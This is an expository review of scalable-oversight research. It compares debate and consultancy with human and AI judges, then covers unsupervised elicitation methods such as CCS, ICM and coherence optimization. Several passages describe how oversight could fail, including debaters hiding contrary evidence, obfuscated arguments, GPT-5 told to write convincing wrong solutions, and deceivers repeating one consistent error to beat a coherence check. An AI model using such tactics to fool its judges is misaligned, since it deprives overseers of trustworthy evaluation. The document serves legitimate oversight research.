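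The overseer could measure Bob's ability by planting mistakes in arguments she knows are sound and counting how many he notices. She could also test his probabilities on questions whose answers she has already checked. In both cases, she would be using outside input to learn about the debaters. A planted mistake may be easier to find than one that a debater has deliberately hidden, so Bob's score could overstate his reliability.

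## How accurate are judges who can check little?

An overseer who plants mistakes in sound arguments can score a debater because she knows where the mistakes are. Researchers test judges similarly, by choosing questions with known answers, keeping the answers from the judge, and counting how often the judge answers correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on what the judge can check.

### Quotations from a hidden story

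In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges could check only quotations, debate beat consultancy for both people and AI models.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with all of it.

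The researchers also varied what the debaters could show an AI judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was less accurate when it saw arguments without verified quotations. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The alternative-systems objection applies here in practice. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not discover this.

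The human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, and the researchers looked for the cause of each one. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get a key quotation out of the consultant. In 67% of those in debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Judges made an invalid leap of logic in only 4% and 2% of these cases, respectively. They sometimes missed evidence in the transcript, but more often they never saw the passage that would have corrected them.

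This helps explain why judges became more accurate as models became more persuasive in debate, but less accurate as they became more persuasive in consultancy. The researchers made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. A skilled consultant can leave out quotations that count against its answer, but in a debate a skilled opponent will look for them.

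Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran similar comparisons on nine sets of questions, using AI judges of different strengths. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

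### When nothing is hidden

The other six sets in that study included mathematics, logic and science questions, and the judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only questions, one of the two moderately weak judges did slightly better after a debate, and the other's improvement could have been due to chance. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate.

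When the judge can see everything, she learns nothing new from quotations, so the debaters can help her only with the reasoning, and they may also confuse her.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found larger gains using newer models and a different form of debate. A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

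Simple accuracy can overstate how well a judge tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time. The researchers instead used macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identified with how often the judge was right when it applied that label. The judge who approves everything scores 82% for correct solutions and 0% for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

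The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
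| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions without rejecting many more correct ones.

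Argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. In the three pairs that benefited, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only that statement or the full debate. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

### Checking a critique or taking its word

A judge can try to verify a critique, or she can treat it as testimony and decide how far to trust whoever made it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each from the programming experiments.

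In the first problem, a program has to build a tree, or branching diagram, with a given number of points whose sizes add up to a given total. A point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including the point itself. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, from one point of size 3 with two points of size 1 below it. But the proposer's program ruled out a total only if it was smaller than the number of points, so it treated a total of 3 as possible.

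Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge recalculated it independently, tried three points with a total of 3, and rejected the program. It could do this by checking one small case, without knowing how to solve the problem.

In the second problem, the program gave a wrong answer when the input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks, but it hadn't checked the program on 0. Its entry for that input relied on a special rule that wasn't in the program. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

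A judge who takes the critic's word can be only as reliable as the critic. If the critic is right about 80% of solutions, so is she, and if it starts to lie, she will believe the lies. But a counterexample that she has correctly worked through herself is good evidence no matter who suggested it.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from verification. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge checked less often, but the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so either problem could explain the result. In the three pairs that did benefit, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, which could also happen if the judge copied the critic. The critics were also free to say what they thought, so the experiment didn't test whether checking protects a judge from a critic trying to mislead her.

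### When a little checking misleads

Partial checking can make a judge more confident without making her more accurate. The judge who accepted the faulty tree program had checked only cases that the program handled correctly.

*Confirmation bias* found this effect in people. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each person saw an answer written by the AI model GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received research questions from the model, meant to help them test its answer, but these gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

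Looking for support is a poor test of an answer if support is also easy to find for wrong answers. Suppose an online search turns up something favourable for 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Finding support should raise a judge's confidence from 50% to only 56%. If she treats it as near proof, she will become very confident in many wrong answers.

A judge can also check the wrong thing. If a debater says that a bridge opened in 1932 and is now unsafe, confirming the date doesn't help show that the bridge is unsafe, because an honest debater and a dishonest one would both get the date right. But it may make the whole argument seem more reliable. Checking can also lead a judge to distrust an honest debater. Suppose the debater says that the bridge opened in 1932 to great applause, and the records include the date but not the applause. A checker who can answer only yes or no might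 say that the records don't support the statement, even though the debater was right about everything important.

A judge who understood exactly what she could learn from a check would never expect to do worse by making it, since she could always ignore a useless result. A judge can do worse if she reads too much into the result. In the story experiment, a judge who saw only favourable quotations from a consultant couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none.

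### Judges who defer

A judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and accepts an AI model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, she will be right 85% of the time. That is better than either she or the model would do alone, but she catches no mistakes on the questions she couldn't already answer.

*Confirmation bias* suggests that this explains some of the success in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who got the answer right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. If questioning the model helped people catch its errors, we might expect those who got the answer right to have sent more messages. But people may have sent more messages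 on harder questions, so this isn't strong evidence.

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with questions that few people could answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who could question it were right only 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

Deference also makes results for disagreement resolution, an alternative to debate, hard to interpret. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared the two methods on difficult exam questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model had to keep defending its answer in debate, whereas in disagreement resolution the models looked for the point where their reasoning diverged, and either could change its mind. A weak judge then gave a final answer.

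| Method | Average accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge scored low alone because these questions were hard and had more than two options. Once the judge had seen the two models' answers, tossing a coin to choose between them would have given 50% accuracy, so the debate seems to have added almost nothing beyond showing the judge those two answers.

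Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed very little. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge tested for this adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the model that was right persuaded the one that was wrong. The more accurate model in each pair was right on an average of 64.6% of the questions. A judge who always chose that model's answer would have done slightly better without reading anything, although she would have needed some checked answers to identify that model.

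Disagreement resolution also relies on both models honestly looking for the truth, because a dishonest model could refuse to change its mind while persuading an honest one to change. It did better than debate with weaker judges, but debate came out about three points ahead with stronger ones, so debate seems to need a judge who can follow the dispute.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Real overseers usually have some idea of the answer before a debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what judges already believed about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. A judge who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a question about how the United States regulated them. About half of the judges started with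 the right general belief and half with the wrong one. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

Of 92 human judges, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Another group, which had a consultant instead of a debate, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so it would probably have improved a little even if everyone had answered the second time at random.

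The researchers got a stronger result by grouping the human judges and giving more weight to confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also helped identify correct verdicts in the story experiment. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were at least 75% confident after a debate in 65% of verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

The AI judges had mixed results:

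| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models had good prior knowledge of the subject, so their accuracy had less room to rise than the human judges' and more room to fall. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse from the same starting level. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, ended up no better than guessing and seems to have lost the knowledge it started with.

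Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time, and debate lowered this to 8%. With a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%. So debate made the model more likely to give the answer it already favored. This may only show that the model was following its instructions, whereas people with false beliefs usually haven't been told to keep them.

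A judge's prior opinions may matter even more when there is no correct answer. In their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, Carro and colleagues repeated each question with different models and sides. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average. They attribute this largely to the judge's own beliefs, although one side may have had better arguments. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Nobody can say how accurate these verdicts were, but speaking second does not make a debater's side more likely to be right.

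### Who chooses the wrong answer

Some results conflict because studies differ in how they determine when a model argues for a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. Debate therefore looks much better when compared with the first kind of consultancy than with the second.

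Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, looking separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges were about as likely to believe these consultants when they were wrong as when they were right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, judges were about equally accurate with debate and consultancy when nothing was hidden from them, and more accurate with consultancy when they couldn't see the article. So part of debate's advantage in the early experiments came from forcing consultants to argue for wrong answers.

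It can't have been the whole advantage, because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* let its proposers defend their own solutions and still found gains in three of five pairs.

Two equally accurate judges can also differ in a way that matters for training. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge who believes everything it says is also right 90% of the time, and approves ten wrong answers in a hundred. A second judge approves 95% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. She is just as accurate, but approves only about half as many wrong answers. If a judge's approval decides what a model learns, approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The second judge would therefore usually be better for training, as long as the right answers she rejects don't follow a pattern the model could learn.

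### Questions with an answer key

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers can use only questions that people or computers can settle. Scalable oversight, however, is meant for questions that nobody can easily settle. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This was sensible for scoring, but it favours questions with clear evidence that an honest debater can find.

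An answer key can also be misleading. When Elasky and colleagues tried debates on mathematics problems, models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could correctly show that the reasoning was worthless, but a judge who then rejected the answer would be marked wrong. For some programming problems, the debates revealed that the tests didn't match what the problem asked for, so a judge who was right could have lost points.

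The dishonest debaters may have been unusually weak too. Most of the models in these experiments had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers prompted the models to argue but didn't train them over many debates to win, so the models had little chance to discover tactics such as obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate. A judge who is right 88% of the time against these debaters might do much worse against one that had learned her weaknesses.

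Tests with known answers are more reliable for ruling methods out than for showing that they work. If judges can't recognise the right answer when it is clear and their opponents are poor liars, there is little reason to trust them on harder questions. Success is harder to extend to the questions that matter most, because those questions, unlike the test questions, may be impossible to score.

Researchers could partly avoid this by holding debates about questions whose answers will only be known later, such as whether a drug will succeed in an ongoing trial. Neither the researchers nor the debaters would know the answer at the time, so the test would be closer to real oversight. But the researchers couldn't score the debates until the trial ended.

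## What does a model learn when coherence is its only training signal?

An overseer without an answer key can't reward a model for correct answers. If she rewards the answers that look right to her, the model may learn to exploit her mistakes. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to avoid both problems. It searches for a set of the model's answers or labels that is internally consistent, without using any correct labels. The hope is that the model has already learned the correct answers from its training text and that this search will find them.

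### A probe trained on contradictions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier called a probe reads the activations for each statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is its estimate for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its estimate for the "No" version, training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

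[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The researchers also subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise, the probe could just learn which word came last.

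Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions affected UnifiedQA in much the same way, so it may have been reacting to an unusual prompt and not to the false answers.

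CCS alone can't distinguish true from false. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.01. Swapping the two probabilities leaves both terms unchanged, so a probe that labels every answer wrongly has the same loss as one that labels every answer correctly. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, which they could do only because they had the correct answers.

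They suggested that statements containing "and" could show, without labels, whether a probe had swapped true and false. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but a swapped probe would call it true whenever it called *either* part true. But this test rules out only one of the many wrong sets of answers.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy CCS perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question. In the example of ten yes/no questions, all 1,024 sets of answers would get a perfect score. A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a version of the formula corrected to treat true and false alike. It shows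 that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and gets the same score.

These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training will find them, or even that a probe as simple as the one in CCS can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each review, CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes perfectly distinguished the reviews with "Banana" from those with "Shed".

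Because real data rarely contain anything so odd, the researchers next introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice about the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it left out her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting points.

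Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the first Alice experiment might instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Either way, it found something consistent that wasn't the answer.

Consistency may not have contributed much to the original success of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that ignores whether answers contradict one another, gave answers similar to those from CCS. PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the truth.

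### What the overseer would believe

Stricter tests of consistency would probably rule out features such as bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would rule out features that represent other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a language model predict what people write, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect many features to resemble truth this closely, whereas Burns had suggested that there would be only a few, so people could list them and pick the right one.

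The overseer's own beliefs may be the hardest to rule out. Suppose she has an opinion on 1,000 questions and is right about 900 of them, but doesn't know which 100 she has wrong. If she grades by her own opinions, a model that reports what she would believe scores 1,000, while a model that reports the truth scores only 900. Checking questions whose answers she knows doesn't help, because both models get those right. She could tell them apart by measuring whether an answer that surprised her was correct.

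Alice's opinion was easier to find than the truth about the reviews, and an overseer's opinion may also be easy to find if she has hinted at it in the prompt. The truth is plausibly easier to find than a person's considered view of a hard question, since working out what somebody would believe takes an extra step.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model could predict from one another. A pretrained model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. ICM gives a set of labels the score

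U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other labeled examples. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
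3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false. The first two claims can't have the same label, and neither can the last two, which leaves four ways. The labels are more predictable if claims 2 and 4 match, since both rank the honest option higher, so coherence narrows the choice to two. The model then has to use its knowledge of English, specifically what "harmless" means, to pick the right one, which labels claims 2 and 4 true.

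Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, labelled or not, and give it the label the model finds most likely given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
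4. Accept the change if the score goes up. If it goes down, accept the change only sometimes, and less often as the search continues.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps could correct the labels.

They then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or an answer key.

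| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, each supplied label came from one person, and the test used the majority view of four people. In the other rows, the supplied labels were the correct answers. On the last task, five annotators were right only 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80% without seeing any correct labels.

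ICM also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure what that model rewards, which might differ from what is true.

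Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It couldn't find this standard because nothing in the model's training connected good poetry with the sun.

### Does mutual prediction do the work?

Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to mutual prediction. Logical consistency mattered less on the questions about misconceptions, but without it, ICM nearly always gave every pair of chatbot replies the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

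Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested whether simpler techniques could explain ICM's results. In one, the model sees examples with random labels, which at least indicate the kind of task. In another, called bootstrapping, the model sees its own earlier answers and answers again. According to a later paper by several of the same researchers, bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as ICM's and takes much less compute. Bootstrapping may still reward mutual prediction indirectly, because each round of answers depends on the last. But if a model can do nearly as well by rereading its own answers, most of the accuracy probably comes from what it already knew.

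Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that these techniques may fail where people hold prominent, consistent false beliefs. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of those beliefs could predict each one very well from the others.

### Coherence as joint predictability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

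coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁ and a₂) + …

With the sign reversed, this quantity is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions, so the most coherent set of answers is the one the model can compress most.

Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, a set of unrelated answers can score well if each is probable, even though none supports another. Their coherence therefore combines how well the answers fit together with how plausible the model finds each one on its own. Philosophers usually mean something different by coherence, and Shogenji's measure removes the effect of individual plausibility by dividing the statements' joint probability by the product of their separate probabilities.

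In one example, a model predicts which sauce someone has with burgers and which with fries. It gives mayonnaise with both a probability of 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 equally among four pairs, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise with both is the most coherent pair, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on the fries.

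If these probabilities are right, mayonnaise with both is the best choice for someone who needs both answers to be correct. But it gets only 30% of individual answers right on average, while mustard and ketchup gets 35%. So maximising coherence can lower average accuracy even when the model's probabilities are right.

### A guarantee that needs some correct answers

Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can help a learner who has some correct answers to go on. Suppose she knows the answers to *N* randomly chosen questions, and picks the set of answers that best combines agreement with those and coherence. Let *B* be the number of bits the model needs to describe the correct answers to all the questions. With probability 1 − δ, her accuracy is at least

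1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 80% accuracy if the correct answers take 100 bits to describe, but only 37% if they take 1,000. With 100 bits and only 400 known answers, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

A model that assigns higher probability to the correct answers therefore gives a better guarantee of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst cases, the best model is the one whose probabilities come closest to those of the process that produced the correct answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained language model. They note that their theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy, so another method could still do better in ordinary cases.

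The guarantee also doesn't cover a learner that has no correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can do just as well, because the model's training text takes the place of known answers. They argue for this informally but don't prove it.

They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a small model with a billion parameters. The method repeatedly discards some of the model's answers and has it write new ones with the remaining answers in view. In 100 runs of 40 rounds each, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Each run's best round, which typically came about halfway through, averaged 45.9%. Some of that peak is luck, since the best of 40 noisy scores will be higher than a typical one. An overseer would also need correct answers to know when to stop.

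On 200 separate problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta, which made the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the search may have mainly brought out an ability the model already had.

Another experiment illustrates how a search for coherence can make answers more alike without making them more informative. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and ran the search for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup that showed this effect most clearly.

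### Catching a deceiver with a weak judge

The most encouraging result for an overseer comes from a test of deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in advanced applied mathematics. It wrote some solutions honestly and was told to make others incorrect but convincing. The judge was a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics.

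When the judge scored solutions by how probable it found each one alone, the deceptive solutions came out ahead. The researchers then used a score that amounts to the logarithm of Shogenji's measure:

log P(all the solutions) − Σ log P(each solution).

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. A false solution can look fine on its own but fit badly with solutions to similar problems, perhaps because it has to avoid steps that would expose the mistake.

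Qiu and colleagues go too far when they say that being plausible across many related problems is "equivalent to actually being truthful". A deceiver could make the same mistake in every solution, such as always dropping a factor of two, and the solutions would still predict one another well. GPT-5 had no reason to try this, since nobody rewarded it for beating the measure. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure might not catch deception that arises naturally or that a model learns by being trained against the measure.

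### A debate without a judge

Qiu and colleagues describe debate as "an exact instance" of coherence optimization. In their version, a model writes one argument that a claim is correct and another that it is incorrect, then repeatedly rewrites each in light of the other. This should produce a pair of arguments to which the model assigns high joint probability.

This leaves out most of what Irving and colleagues proposed. There is no judge, and neither side gains anything by exposing the other's mistakes. The model writes a reply that it rates as likely, which could be a decisive objection or a polite, familiar one. The process also doesn't decide whether the claim is true, since it ends with one argument on each side.

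The mathematics also needs a small repair. In the published procedure, both sides rewrite at the same time, each replying to the other's *previous* argument. The two newest arguments therefore never reply to each other, and after many rounds they become statistically independent. If the model chose sauces this way, it would pair mayonnaise on the burger with ketchup on the fries about 10% of the time, although it assigns that pair almost no probability. Having the two sides take turns fixes the problem.

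The theory may still describe part of what happens when two copies of a model discuss a question and revise their answers. But it can't explain how a judge gets facts from a debate, because the debaters it describes have no judge to convince and no source to quote. So evidence that coherence optimization works isn't evidence that debate with a judge works, or vice versa.

### Where the supervision comes from

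Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the supervision comes from the pretrained prior, the expectations the model acquired from its training text before any task-specific training. Most conspiracy theories contradict much of that text, so the model assigns them low probability.

ICM relies on the pretrained model's prior as well as on coherence. That prior contains information about the world because much of the training text comes from people who had observed what they wrote about. If men's and women's blog posts had shown different patterns, the model would have learned those instead, so its answers about authorship depend on the facts even though nobody supplied labels. ICM couldn't find the researchers' private rule about the sun because the rule had not influenced any of the training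 text.

This arrangement resembles weak foundationalism, in that each answer starts with a little credibility from the training text and coherence strengthens it. Qiu and colleagues similarly write that their method amplifies a truthful tendency that pretrained models already have.

How much truth does the model need to start with? According to Qiu and colleagues, the correct set of answers must be more coherent than the average set the model would produce. This condition is too weak to rule out a coherent falsehood. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to complete sets of answers:

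| Set of answers | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A popular myth | 1/4 | 2 |
| The truth | 1/16 | 4 |
| Each of 704 other sets | 1/1,024 | 10 |

The average set that this model produces takes 7.6 bits, so the truth is much more coherent than average. But a search for the most coherent set will return the myth. The search will find the truth only if the truth is more coherent than *every* rival, including any false belief that most people hold.

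A model's stored input also goes out of date. A model that finished training before a drug trial began would give the same answers however the trial turned out. It could still draw on earlier studies, and it might combine them better than any person has, but searching for coherence can't supply the trial's result. Qiu and colleagues' own historical example also depends on new input. They say that mistaken ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, were usually exposed when they clashed with "new, incoming observations".

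Further training can also change the store. Qiu and colleagues compared how well coherence under different models matched the ratings users gave to eight chatbots. As the models got larger, the match improved most for pretrained models and least for those trained to please users. User ratings are only a rough guide to truth, but this result suggests that an overseer should choose carefully which version of a model she uses to measure coherence.

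### A professor said so

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on data where the truth isn't the most prominent feature. The methods included CCS, PCA and, in place of ICM, bootstrapping, which takes less compute.

In one test, a model had to judge which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. The researchers added a line attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, so the professor was right half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing one solution's punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The model had presumably learned from its training text that professors tend to be right, and a search for coherent labels doesn't penalize relying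 on them.

Canavan and colleagues found the same problem in more natural data. They took political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked whether each was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts. When they asked instead whether the statements were left-wing, the methods labelled them by political leaning, as intended. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched whether the comments were toxic at least as well as whether they were explicit.

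So an overseer who asks about one property may get labels that track another. The pretrained prior contains information about both factual correctness and politics, and either can produce a consistent set of labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes dealing with this by grouping similar activations and removing each group's average. The technique made little difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it with the professor.

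They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the maths and neutral about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this on a scale where 50% means the scores for both were spread in the same way, and values near 100% mean the opinions got nearly neutral scores. No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect. An overseer therefore couldn't use a method's confidence to tell which of her questions had factual answers.

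Even the mix of right and wrong examples can matter, and an overseer with no labels wouldn't know what mix she had. CCS got much worse at judging maths when all the solutions it trained on were correct. With only correct solutions, the version of each statement that ends in "true" is always the true one, so removing the difference between the two words also removes the difference between truth and falsehood. CCS did as well as usual or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, although by the same logic this should have been just as harmful. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

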